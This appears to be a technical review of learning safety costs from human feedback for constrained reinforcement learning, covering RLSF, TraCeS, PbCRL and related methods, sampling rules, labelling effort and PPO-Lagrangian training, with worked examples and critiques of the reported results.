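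They attribute this to the model, but the Bradley-Terry formula places no condition on how costs are spread across runs. A likelier cause is that the loss flattens out as the gap in cost between two runs grows. At a gap of 3, the model already gives a 95% probability that an evaluator will prefer the less costly run, and widening the gap to 30 lowers the loss by less than 0.05. Collecting more answers about the same pair helps very little. A gap of 7 implies that an evaluator will prefer the costlier run about once in 1,100 comparisons, and a gap of 10 about once in 22,000, so it would take tens of thousands of comparisons to tell the two gaps apart. A large gap can be estimated by adding up smaller gaps between runs of intermediate severity, if the data contain enough of these runs.

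Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy trained on a learned cost will stay within the true threshold. In the Button task, the plain Bradley-Terry cost was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's (82% versus 80%), but the policy trained on it exceeded the threshold, while the policy trained on PbCRL's cost did not.

### Asking about task and safety separately

Collecting separate comparisons for reward and cost comes from work on language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) showed crowdworkers several answers to the same prompt and had them rank the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The workers also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

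One reply can be both more helpful and more harmful than another, as when a prompt asks how to become a serial killer and one reply gives details while the other refuses. A worker asked only which reply is better must first decide how much each quality matters, and workers agreed less often on that question than on separate questions about helpfulness and harm. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they judge a delivery run that is fast but reckless.

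To locate the limit, Dai and colleagues imagined an answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe and gave it a cost of zero. A label of "unsafe" then means that an answer is more harmful than the imaginary one, so the same Bradley-Terry formula fits labels and comparisons together. When they instead used the output of an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less. This is good evidence that comparisons add something to labels, but only for text, where each answer receives one cost, whereas a robot needs a cost for every step.

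*Safe RLHF* also has the averaging problem. Dai and colleagues first require every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because this is hard to enforce, they limit the average cost instead and add an adjustable margin. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out, the method gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the limit.

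### PbCRL's loss

PbCRL applies the same idea to robots. Li and colleagues imagine a threshold trajectory whose true cost is exactly the unknown limit and whose learned cost is zero. The probability that an evaluator labels a run safe is then $\sigma(-C)$, which is 88% for a learned cost of −2 and 27% for a cost of 1. Averaged over the data, the loss is

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(C(\tau_{\text{worse}})-C(\tau_{\text{safer}})\big)-\Big[y\ln\sigma(-C)+(1-y)\ln\sigma(C-\delta)\Big]-\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{H},$$

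where $y$ is 1 for a safe label and 0 for an unsafe one. The first term fits the comparisons and the bracket fits the labels. Setting $\delta$ and $\zeta$ to zero gives the loss from *Safe RLHF*.

The number $\delta$ is the upper edge of what Li and colleagues call a dead zone. Without it, training does little to raise an unsafe run's cost once that cost is well above zero. At a learned cost of 1, the gradient of the label term is −0.27 without $\delta$ and −0.50 with $\delta=1$, so training pushes the cost up almost twice as strongly. The aim is to spread unsafe runs further above the limit and so raise the estimated average.

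The last term, which Li and colleagues call a signal-to-noise ratio, rewards the network for giving different runs different costs. $\mathrm{Var}(C)$ is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, and $H$ is the entropy of the comparison labels, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The reasoning is that a policy learns slowly from a cost that is nearly the same everywhere. Li and colleagues show that the cost gradient used to train the policy has an upper bound that grows with the variance, but raising that bound doesn't guarantee a larger gradient. $H$ doesn't depend on the cost network, and if the program shows each pair in random order, it stays near $\ln 2$ however good or bad the labels are, so the term is in effect a bonus for variance.

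The first stage of fitting, on stored runs, uses 90% of the labels and keeps $\delta$ fixed at 1. In the second stage, during policy training, the program also adjusts $\delta$ with each small batch of new labels, so that the share of runs the network classifies as unsafe better matches the share that evaluators reject. If evaluators reject 30% of a batch and the network only 20%, the network is underestimating the danger. This check counts the runs with costs above zero but, like the labels, doesn't reflect how far above zero they are. The learned cost in the table above would pass it perfectly.

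The stored runs came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent. Elsewhere in the study, PPO-Lagrangian agents train on the true cost. If this one did too, its runs probably clustered around the true limit, where labels are most informative. A designer without a written cost function would have to start with less informative data.

### Does the dead zone recover the tail?

Li and colleagues support the dead zone with a three-step proof. First, the dead zone always strengthens the upward push on an unsafe run's cost. Second, given the same starting cost and step size, an unsafe run has a higher cost with the dead zone than without it after any number of training steps. Third, more runs therefore have costs above any given level, which they describe as a heavier right tail.

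A plain upward shift in costs would meet the same conditions. For example, moving a bell curve to the right puts more of it above any given level, but its tail falls away just as quickly as before. The proof shows that unsafe runs get higher costs, but not that the costs come to resemble the true ones.

The update rule in the proof also implies that the dead zone raises each unsafe run's cost by less than $\delta$. A training step with the dead zone changes a cost of $C$ exactly as the plain loss would change a cost of $C-\delta$. The dead-zone cost minus $\delta$ therefore follows the plain rule from a lower starting point and stays below the plain-loss cost. With long training, the increase approaches $\delta$ for every unsafe run, whether it contains one light touch or ten collisions.

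For example, the three runs above have learned costs of −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, measured from the threshold and divided by 10, and their average is −0.5. With $\delta=1$, the third cost can rise to at most 1.5 and the average to −0.17, so the program still accepts the policy. With $\delta=2$, the third cost can approach 2.5 and the average 0.17, so the program correctly rejects the policy. The dead zone makes the program more cautious, but the third run's learned cost remains far below its true cost, which is 6.5 on this scale.

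This argument covers only the label term and, like the proof, assumes that each run's cost can vary independently. In practice one network produces all the costs, and the comparisons and the variance bonus can spread out the costs of unsafe runs. The full method may therefore recover more of the tail than the theory shows, which makes the measurements important.

### Distances and ablations

Li and colleagues used the 2-Wasserstein distance to measure how far each learned cost distribution was from the true one. This distance is roughly the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other.

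| Task | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 16.8 | 42.7 | 68.1 |
| Push | 20.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| Button | 44.3 | 78.8 | 165.5 |

PbCRL is clearly closest in all three tasks. The RLSF figures are less informative because Li and colleagues attribute the method's overestimated costs to labels on long segments, and Chirra and colleagues had avoided such labels in Goal.

However, the distance does not isolate the tail. For one-dimensional quantities, its square is the sum of three parts, which measure the differences in average, spread and shape. A cost that had only shifted towards the correct average would also score better. Reporting the three parts separately would show whether PbCRL recovers the shape. The distance also depends on units, and the scale of a learned cost is partly arbitrary.

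Li and colleagues varied $\delta$ during the first stage of fitting, and the results of this ablation fit the simpler explanation at least as well. The true costs in the table are those of the policies trained on each learned cost.

| $\delta$ | Goal: distance | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Push: distance | Push: true cost (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 28.1 | 36.1 | 42.5 |
| 0.1 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 35.8 | 40.3 |
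| 1 | 16.8 | 18.5 | 20.3 | 34.9 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 16.5 | 23.6 | 30.9 |

The true cost falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, as expected of a parameter that controls caution. The distance is smallest at $\delta = 1$ and then grows again because a larger shift overshoots. Finding this best value required the true costs, which a designer would not have in practice, but it is encouraging that the same value worked best in both tasks.

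Li and colleagues also tried making the plain Bradley-Terry method more cautious by training it against a lower threshold. In Goal, where the true limit is 20, they used 18, 15 and 10. This reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance of reward and safety than PbCRL, which is evidence that not every shift works as well as the dead zone. But lowering the threshold has the same effect as raising the cost of every run, including the safe ones, while the dead zone directly raises the cost of only the unsafe ones. A fairer test would add a constant to the cost of the unsafe runs alone.

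The variance bonus mainly speeds up training. Halfway through training in Goal, the policy's true cost was 18.4 with the bonus and 24.8 without it. By the end, the costs were almost equal, but the reward was 23.4 with the bonus and 20.7 without it. A bonus ten times as large cut the final reward to 6.5. The second stage of fitting also helped. Policies trained on the first-stage cost alone slightly exceeded the limits in Goal and Push, with costs of 22.7 and 37.5, while policies trained with the full method stayed within both limits.

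The dead zone made almost no difference to the distance in driving. In Driver's blocked-road scenario, the distance was 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for plain Bradley-Terry. Li and colleagues suggest that lane lines and minimum gaps already constrain the costs tightly. Yet they report that the plain Bradley-Terry policy exceeded its limit in that scenario and PbCRL's did not, a difference that the measured distance does not explain.

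### Pooling evaluators who disagree

When comparisons come from several evaluators, researchers usually pool the answers and fit a single cost. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model fitted this way ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers it to another option.

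A Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose a robot in a hospital corridor can either pass close to people or take a wide detour that briefly blocks a doorway. The close pass hardly bothers 60% of the people, but it frightens the other 40%, who are unsteady on their feet.

| | Cost to the 60% | Cost to the 40% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Wide detour | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

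The detour is much safer on average, but 60% of the answers favour the close pass, so the learned cost ranks the close pass as safer. If evaluators gave numbers instead, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the averages. However, people are less consistent when they give numbers than when they compare, as Chirra and colleagues argue.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead fit a range of possible scores to each option, with a wide range indicating that evaluators disagree. In their tests on language models, avoiding options with a wide range made the preference model much less likely to favour responses that break safety rules. A robot's designer could do something similar by setting the cost of a manoeuvre near the top of its range, which would protect the minority of people it frightens.

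### Different goals, shared ideas of danger

Disagreement among evaluators about goals is less serious if they agree about what is dangerous. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown study evaluators who only say which run they prefer, without separating task from safety. Each evaluator has their own task reward, but all share a penalty $K$ for every unsafe step.

By the first theorem, a single reward fitted to the pooled answers ranks every safe run above every unsafe one if the penalty $K$ is greater than $2L\,r_{\max}$, where $L$ is the number of steps in a run and personal rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. On a 100-step delivery with personal rewards between −1 and 1, the total personal rewards of two runs can differ by at most 200. With a penalty above 200, one unsafe step outweighs any advantage, so even an evaluator who loves speed prefers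 the slowest safe run to any unsafe one. All evaluators then agree about every pair of a safe and an unsafe run, and a Borda count preserves any unanimous preference.

This condition is demanding, since few people would judge one brief lapse worse than the worst possible safe trip. The experiments did not meet it, because Lin and Brown used $K=10$ and the condition requires more than 32 in the Reach environment and 128 in Run. They kept $K$ low because larger penalties made it hard for the simulated robots to explore. The reward fitted to the pooled answers still scored safe runs above unsafe ones in the two environments where they plotted it, so the condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary.

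The second theorem shows that if one group supplies a large enough share of the answers, the pooled ranking becomes identical to that group's ranking and so reflects its personal goals too. The required share depends on the pairs of runs that evaluators disagree about, and on how many other runs the large group ranks between the two. The theorem is very weak in its general form, because whenever two groups' rankings differ, the required share is $1-1/n$ for $n$ runs, or 99.9% for 1,000 runs. This is because the groups must then disagree about some pair that the large group ranks next to each other.

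A sharper version in the appendix is more useful because it requires only a bare majority when two groups rank the runs in exactly opposite orders. Lin and Brown's HalfCheetah environment is close to this case, since one group wants the robot to run forwards and the other wants it to run backwards.

### Combining skills instead of rewards

One way to reuse a pooled reward is to add it to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown tested this in six simulated environments, weighting the pooled reward from 0.1 to 1. With a low weight, the robot performed the task well but committed many violations. With a weight of 0.9, it was safe but did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's goal.

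An alternative is to combine behaviours. An encoder network converts 16 comparisons from one evaluator into four numbers that summarise what that person seems to want. A second network learns a reward that depends on this summary, and a policy learns to act well for any summary. Each setting of the four numbers produces a different skill, such as "go to the north-east corner without entering a hazard". For a new task, a high-level policy chooses a skill at every step and receives only the new task's reward. In Reach, evaluators wanted the robot in one of the four corners, and the high-level policy combined the corner skills to reach other points on the map. Because all evaluators dislike danger, every skill and any combination of skills should avoid it.

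In the main robustness test, one group supplied ten times as many answers as each of the others. In the table, a reward of 1 equals that of a policy trained with the true safety cost, and a cost of 1 equals that of a policy that ignored safety. Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL are two versions of the skill method, and Safe-CPL trains its skills directly on the comparisons instead of on a learned reward.

| | Equal groups: reward / cost | Ten to one: reward / cost |
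|---|---|---|
| Combined rewards, average over all weights | 1.07 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.45 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.04 |

The skills were clearly safer and hardly affected by the imbalance. The first row exaggerates the contrast because it includes weights that no sensible designer would choose. With equal weights on the two rewards and equal groups, combined rewards scored 0.82 for reward and 0.05 for cost, much closer to the skills' scores. About three quarters of the rise in cost from 0.35 to 0.45 came from Run, where the standard deviation across runs was as large as the average. The evidence that the skills withstand an imbalance is therefore stronger than the evidence that an imbalance makes combined rewards unsafe.

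Comparisons that reflected only safety worked at least as well. Adding the reward learned from them to the task reward gave a reward of 1.04 and a cost of 0.01, without any skills. Asking about safety alone is therefore the better choice for anyone still collecting data. The skill method is more useful for existing records that mix several aims, but those records must show which answers came from the same person. The method also produces no separate cost that an engineer could inspect or set a threshold on.

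Lin and Brown prove that if every skill is perfectly safe, switching between skills is safe too. Real skills are imperfect, and a switch can put the robot in a situation that was rare in the new skill's training, such as entering a bend at a speed that only the previous skill uses. The proof also covers only hard constraints, not limits such as one unsafe step per run. Suppose one skill is unsafe only on the first step and another only on the second. Each meets the limit alone, but a policy that switches from the first skill to the other after one step commits two violations. Keeping the same skill for the whole run avoids this, but the robot can then do fewer tasks.

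Evaluators may also agree on what is dangerous but differ in how much danger they tolerate. Lin and Brown show that the only limit they all agree on is the most permissive one. If nine evaluators reject any run with more than 5 unsafe steps and a tenth accepts up to 50, all ten reject only runs with more than 50.

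## Choosing which trajectories to show and counting the labels

Evaluators need to keep labelling trajectories while the policy is changing, because training takes it into situations that no evaluator has judged. For example, once a car learns to stay on the road, it starts driving faster and tries to overtake slower traffic. If all the labels come from early runs that ended with the car leaving the road, the cost function must extrapolate to estimate how dangerous the overtaking is. Chirra and colleagues tested the RLSF classifier on runs it had not yet been trained on and found it less accurate on those with many unfamiliar states.

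A policy in the RLSF experiments produced on the order of 10,000 trajectories during training, more than evaluators could judge, so the program needs a rule for choosing which ones to show.

### Novelty sampling

RLSF shows a trajectory only if it contains enough states unlike any the evaluator has already seen. Since a state almost never repeats exactly, RLSF first groups similar states using SimHash, which turns each state into a short binary code.

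At the start of training, the program fills a table $A$ with random numbers and keeps it fixed. To code a state $s$, which is a list of numbers, it multiplies the state by each row of the table and keeps only the signs of the results:

$$\phi(s) = \mathrm{sgn}(A s).$$

Suppose a state has a position of 3 and a speed of 1, and the rows of the table are (1, −2), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 1). The results are 1, −2 and 2.5, so the code is + − +. A nearby state with a position of 3.2 and a speed of 1.1 gets the same code, while a position of 1 and a speed of 3 gives − + +. More rows let the program distinguish states more finely. Ten rows allow at most 1,024 codes. The program soon treats every state as familiar if there are too few rows, and treats nearly every state as new if there are too many.

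The program counts how often each code has appeared in the trajectories it has shown. A state is novel if its code has a count of zero, and the program shows any trajectory with at least $e$ novel states, a threshold the designer chooses. After the evaluator labels a trajectory, the program adds its states to the counts before checking the next one, so a near copy from the same round usually won't be shown.

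The text of the paper gives this rule, but the pseudocode has the opposite sign, so a trajectory is novel if enough of its states have counts above zero. This is almost certainly a misprint, because all the counts start at zero and the evaluator would never see a trajectory.

Novelty sampling takes little computation because it needs only a table of counts, whereas a common alternative trains several networks and looks for trajectories on which they disagree. Novelty sampling also needs no schedule, because the number of new states falls as the policy settles. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how much feedback it will need. RLSF used about 4,170 trajectories' worth of feedback on Walker2d in the original experiments, and about 15,230 when Low and colleagues ran it on the same simulated robot with different settings.

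The rule also doesn't select trajectories to recheck earlier labels. By the time a harmless stretch of road has wrongly been given a cost, its states are no longer new, so the evaluator will see more trajectories along it only if they contain enough new states elsewhere. The same applies to labelling mistakes, which matter little when a script provides the labels but a good deal when people do.

SimHash can also give very different states the same code, because the code depends only on the proportions between the numbers in a state. A state with position 6 and speed 2 gets the same code as one with position 3 and speed 1, although the faster state may be far more dangerous. Chirra and colleagues saw no improvement when they extracted features from the state before coding it, so this may be a minor problem in their tasks.

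### Against random and entropy sampling

Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with two other ways of choosing trajectories. Random sampling picks them blindly. Entropy sampling picks those on which the classifier is least sure, measured by the average over the run of

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is a state's estimated probability of being safe. This is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and only 0.06 when $p$ is 0.99.

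Entropy sampling and random sampling each ran under two schedules. One showed the same number of trajectories after every round of training, and the other reduced the number in proportion to $1/t$, so the tenth round got a tenth as many as the first. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 queries on average, and the alternatives had a budget of 2,000. Entropy sampling beat random sampling, and the falling schedule beat the fixed one, but novelty sampling beat all four combinations.

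Novelty sampling should work better than entropy sampling because a neural network can be confidently wrong about a state unlike anything in its training data. If the training data contains no overtakes and the network gives one a 0.99 chance of being safe, entropy sampling will skip that trajectory, but novelty sampling will show it to the labeler.

Still, the result rests on three training runs per method. Novelty sampling also chooses both which trajectories to show and how many to show in each round, and the schedules alone made a visible difference. Some of its advantage may therefore come from when it asks for labels. A cleaner test would have random sampling show as many trajectories in each round as novelty sampling did.

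### Choosing by uncertainty in TraCeS

TraCeS uses the spread of its predicted costs to choose what to show. For each recorded trajectory the program computes the coefficient of variation, which is the uncertainty in the total cost divided by its expected value:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}(c_t)}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}(c_t)} .$$

It sends the highest-scoring trajectories for labelling if their scores exceed a minimum, and refits the cost function once at least 20 new ones have accumulated.

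Dividing by the expected cost stops the program from asking about disastrous runs, whose predicted costs are large and imprecise. But it can also favour runs that hardly need a label. A run with an expected cost of 0.001 and an uncertainty of 0.002 scores 2, even though it is almost certainly fine. A run with an expected cost of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.35 scores only 0.5, even though its chance of being acceptable is about 50% and a label would be valuable. The network also predicts the uncertainty, so here too it can be overconfident about unfamiliar states.

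Low and colleagues compared the rule with random choice in 12 tasks, with 1,000 labelled trajectories and a cost limit of 25. In Hopper, the policy's average cost was 18.0 with the rule and 31.1 with random choice. In BallRun, where a ball rolls down an avenue, it was 24.3 with the rule and 30.8 with random choice. Both methods met the limit in the other ten tasks.

The Hopper result is uncertain because the eight training runs with random choice varied so much. Their average of 31.1 has a standard error of about 8, so it could easily have come out below 25. The BallRun runs varied less, so that result is better evidence. In the ten tasks where both versions passed, random choice gave the lower cost in five, though uncertainty sampling earned more reward in eight. Uncertainty sampling looks like a modest improvement that helps most in tasks where training is erratic. Nobody appears to have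 tested it against novelty sampling with the same cost model, which is the comparison a designer would want.

### What 1,000 labelled trajectories means

With 1,000 labelled trajectories, TraCeS kept the average cost under the limit in all 12 tasks, while the baseline that learns a cost and a threshold together did so in only two. The main experiments used about 5,700 trajectories. Using fewer mostly affected TraCeS's reward, which fell by a quarter in Walker2d but barely changed in CarRun.

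However, each labelled trajectory has 50 labels, because the script judged each 1,000-step run every 20 steps. That makes 50,000 labels in all. A person could supply the same information with much less effort. TraCeS assumes that a violation cannot be undone, so the evaluator only has to mark when the run became unacceptable, and the other labels follow from that.

Judging the runs less often weakens the result. When the script judged them every 100 steps instead of every 20, Hopper's cost rose from 18.0 to 26.3 and Walker2d's from 22.6 to 28.0, both slightly over the limit. Ant and HalfCheetah stayed under it.

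The count of 1,000 also leaves out the stored labels that TraCeS used to train its cost model before the policy started learning. When Low and colleagues removed this pretraining in four tasks, the policies still met the limit but earned 2% to 18% less reward than in the main experiments.

### The bill for a human evaluator

Chirra and colleagues report how many trajectories RLSF showed in each task, so we can estimate how long people would take to supply the labels. The estimates in the table are based on the assumption that an evaluator needs two seconds for each label and that recordings play at ten steps per second.

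| Task | Trajectories shown | Steps in each | Labels | Hours to answer | Hours to watch once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 500 | 890 | 0.5 | 12 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 1,000 | 4,113 | 2.3 | 114 |
| Driver, overtaking | 2,912 | 100 | 291,000 | 162 | 8 |
| Driver, lane change | 3,511 | 100 | 351,000 | 195 | 10 |
| Driver, blocked road | 6,242 | 100 | 624,000 | 347 | 17 |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 7,892,000 | 4,384 | 219 |

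Point Circle takes one label per run, and one person could watch all 890 runs in two working days. The same person would need about nine weeks of full-time labelling for the blocked road and more than two years for Point Goal. These figures are for one training run, and the researchers repeated each experiment six times. If three people labelled everything so that their answers could be compared, the hours would triple.

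RLSF's good results in driving and in steering around obstacles show that it works with hundreds of thousands of error-free labels. A script can supply that many, but a small panel of people could produce only a few thousand, and the results don't show how well RLSF would work with so few.

With a better interface, an evaluator could watch the recording and mark where each unsafe stretch begins and ends instead of answering for every step. This would bring the amount of work closer to the figures in the last column of the table, and labeling the blocked road would take perhaps a week. But pressing a button late would mislabel several steps, so the labels could miss the brief contacts in Point Goal altogether. Chirra and colleagues did not test labels with errors of this kind.

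Comparisons take no less labeling time. Li and colleagues allowed each method in their robot and driving experiments 20,000 queries. If each query means watching two 1,000-step runs, a labeler would need about 1,100 hours to watch them all.

### Ways to need fewer labels

The obvious way to reduce labeling is to use longer segments. In Point Goal, one label for every 20 steps would cut the number of labels from 7.9 million to about 395,000 and the time from 4,384 hours to 219. Even longer segments would save little more time, because the evaluator still has to watch the whole run. But longer segments also cause more false alarms, which badly hurt the policy in Point Goal.

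Another option is to collect most of the labels before training starts. In PbCRL, 18,000 of the 20,000 queries are about stored runs, and the other 2,000 come during training. People can label stored runs at their own pace without keeping a robot idle. But collecting labels early doesn't reduce the total number needed, and the stored runs have to resemble what the policy will do later. PbCRL still needed the last 2,000 queries to stay within its limits.

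A designer can also reuse an existing cost function. Chirra and colleagues applied one to a second robot without collecting new labels, but its inputs had to exclude readings of the robot's own motion, such as its speed. Without new labels, the human feedback also doesn't cover situations that only the second robot gets into.

The smallest label counts come from *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026), which trains a policy on a fixed archive of recorded runs and never lets it gather new data. In the simplest version tested, a script labels 50 to 400 randomly chosen runs by whether each went over its cost limit. A classifier trained on these labels scores every run in the archive, and the policy learns to copy the actions in the best-scoring ones. The resulting policies met the limit in 11 to 13 of 15 simulated tasks, depending on the number of labels. Policies that copied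 the same number of randomly selected runs met it in only one. A person could watch 200 such runs in less than six hours.

The main version learns the scores from comparisons of short clips and keeps 200 yes-or-no labels aside to check the selection. Suppose the selection includes 30 of the 200 labelled runs, and four or fewer of those are unsafe. There would be a less than 10% chance of finding so few if more than a quarter of the whole selection were unsafe, so the program can issue a certificate that at most a quarter is. It issued a certificate in 4 of the 15 tasks and reported that it could not in the other 11. With 200 labels, this version met the cost limit in 12 tasks and the simple classifier did in 11, so the main benefit of the comparisons was to free the labels for the check.

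These methods need so few labels because they only have to sort existing whole runs. They don't identify which steps were unsafe or produce a cost to train a policy against. The archive must also contain runs that are both safe and useful. In three tasks, even a policy that copied only the truly safe runs broke the limit. In another, PointButton1, the policy from the main version was safe but got a reward of −0.1, compared with 7.5 for a policy that copied the entire archive. All the labels here also came from a script.

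## Training a policy against the learned cost

Once a learned cost function can score every step, methods designed for known costs can train the policy. RLSF, TraCeS and PbCRL all use PPO-Lagrangian. This method combines PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves a policy through small updates, with a Lagrange multiplier, which makes it possible to maximise one quantity while keeping another under a limit.

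### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

The multiplier, written $\lambda$, is a weight on cost that is never negative. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the policy's expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $d$ for the threshold. The program looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

and keeps adjusting $\lambda$ as it goes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the weight as a learned price of violating the constraint. Each round of training has five steps:

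1. The current policy runs for a number of episodes, and the program records every state, action and reward.
2. The learned cost function assigns a cost to each recorded step.
3. Two networks called critics predict the future reward and the future cost from each state. An action's reward advantage, $A^R$, is how much more reward followed it than the critic predicted. Its cost advantage, $A^C$, is the same for cost.
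4. The program combines the two as $A = A^R - \lambda A^C$. It makes actions with a positive $A$ more likely and actions with a negative $A$ less likely.
5. The program updates the weight. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rule,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big),$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is the average total cost in this round's episodes and $\eta$ is a step size.

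Suppose pulling out to overtake has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5. With a cost weight of 1, the combined score is 1.5, so the car learns to overtake more often. Raising the weight to 5 lowers the score to −0.5, and the car learns to overtake less often.

PPO limits how much the policy changes in each round. In TraCeS the limit is 20%, so once an action's probability has risen from 10% to 12%, raising it further in that round doesn't improve the training objective. The limit is useful because the advantages are estimated from the old policy's runs and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one.

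Suppose the threshold is 25, the learned cost averages 40 and the step size is 0.01, the value used in RLSF. The weight rises by $0.01 \times (40-25) = 0.15$, whatever the true cost is. If the true cost is only 20, the policy is already within its limit and the weight should have fallen by 0.05. After 20 such rounds the weight is 3 higher, and a policy that was safe from the start has become needlessly cautious. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the learned cost is 20 and the true cost is 40, the weight falls by 0.05 a round until it reaches zero, and training then maximizes reward with no constraint on cost.

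A suitable step size also depends on the units of the cost, which are partly arbitrary when the cost is learned. Multiplying every cost and the threshold by 10 leaves the problem unchanged but makes the penalty grow a hundred times as fast, because the weight rises ten times as fast and each unit of weight subtracts ten times as much from an action's score. TraCeS uses a step size of 0.035 and rescales its costs during training, which reduces this sensitivity.

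### Overshooting the limit

The weight reflects past violations, so it lags behind the policy. Suppose it has climbed to 3 by the time the average cost falls to the limit of 25. The update then leaves it at 3, and if that is more than is needed to keep the cost there, the cost keeps falling. Even at an average cost of 15, the weight drops by only 0.1 a round. It can then fall too far and let the cost rise over the limit again.

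The best-known remedy is the PID method of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, which also accounts for how far the cost is over the limit now and how fast it is changing. *PPO-EAL* (2026), a method for robot control, adds a correction for the rate of change that damps the swings without altering where the weight can settle. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a shorter lag and fewer violations than earlier versions, with competitive reward.

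When Low and colleagues gave PPO-Lagrangian the true cost and a limit of 25, its average cost still exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 tasks. The PID version exceeded it in one. So when a policy trained on a learned cost exceeds its limit, the cost function isn't necessarily at fault. A steadier update can't correct a bad cost function, because it only brings the policy more smoothly to the wrong limit.

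Li and colleagues prove that PbCRL converges to a locally optimal policy under the learned constraint, but the proof does not extend to the true constraint. The proof also assumes that the cost function adjusts fastest, the policy more slowly and the weight slowest, but the actual algorithm refits the cost function only once every several policy updates.

These methods don't make training safe. Low and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind aim to satisfy the constraint eventually, and that early exploration can produce unsafe runs. A real vehicle needs a separate safeguard to prevent accidents during training.

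### Which errors correct themselves

The learned cost determines where the policy goes, and the policy's runs supply the next labels. This loop corrects some errors and preserves others.

Suppose a warehouse robot can use two aisles. The east aisle is harmless, but it has appeared in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones, so RLSF gives it a cost of 1. Another 20 safe passes would raise the safe share to one half and remove the cost, but the robot has learned to avoid the aisle, so those passes never happen. The west aisle is dangerous, but the robot has never been there and the network misclassifies it as safe. Nothing discourages the robot from entering, and when it does, the evaluator labels the segments unsafe and the program corrects the cost.

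Chirra and colleagues point out this asymmetry, which tends to make policies overly cautious rather than unsafe. That is a good tradeoff in a simulator, but a real robot has to act dangerously before anyone can correct the learned cost, and even then the evaluator has to see the run and recognise the danger.

Discarding old labels makes the caution worse, as Chirra and colleagues found when they kept only about two rounds of feedback. In the example, the labels from the 30 safe passes through the east aisle would be discarded after two rounds, and the network's estimate for that aisle would then depend on labels from nearby places.

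The experiment doesn't show whether this forgetting or the policy's avoidance matters more. A follow-up could keep only the recent feedback but occasionally send the robot through areas it avoids. If the excess caution disappeared, avoidance would be the main cause. None of the three methods includes such detours, but they might be worth adding either way, at least where a person can first check that the area is safe.

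### Loosening the threshold

A simple remedy for excess caution is to raise the cost limit $d$. Chirra and colleagues add a constant $\delta$ to it to offset the false alarms that come from labelling whole segments. If the learned cost overstates a policy's true cost by $b$, a policy that meets the raised limit has a true cost of at most $d + \delta - b$, so it also meets the original limit if $\delta$ is no larger than $b$. For example, if $d = 25$ and $b = 12$, a $\delta$ of 10 keeps the true cost to 23 or less, while a $\delta$ of 20 allows it to reach 33.

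Of the several values of $b$ tested in Car Circle, where the overestimation was judged to be relatively high, larger ones gave better results. However, the policy is no longer guaranteed to stay within the true limit, because $b$ is not known in advance.

Another difficulty is that $b$ changes during training, because it counts the harmless states with a false cost that the current policy visits. If the policy learns to avoid these states, $b$ shrinks towards zero, and the policy can use all of $\delta$ for real violations. The reward in the Circle tasks encourages this by drawing the robot towards the forbidden region. A designer could estimate $b$ by asking evaluators to label every step of a few dozen recent runs, but would have to repeat this as the policy changed.

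### Results in simulation

All three studies compare their policies with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. The table summarises the main results, averaged over several training runs unless otherwise noted.

| | RLSF | TraCeS | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 11 robot tasks, 3 Driver scenarios | 12 robot tasks, including a drone | 6 robot tasks, 2 Driver scenarios |
| Labels | whole run in 7 robot tasks; every step in the other 4 and in Driver | run so far, every 5 or 20 steps | comparisons and safe/unsafe labels on whole runs |
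| True limit | 0, 35 or 40 in robot tasks | 25 | 5 to 40 in robot tasks; 0.1 in Driver |
| Average cost within the limit | 3 of the 4 robot tasks with a limit above zero | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Reward compared with known-cost training | within about 80% of the best run in 7 of 11 robot tasks | 79% to 99% in 11 tasks, 154% in Hopper | 67% to nearly 100% in robot tasks |

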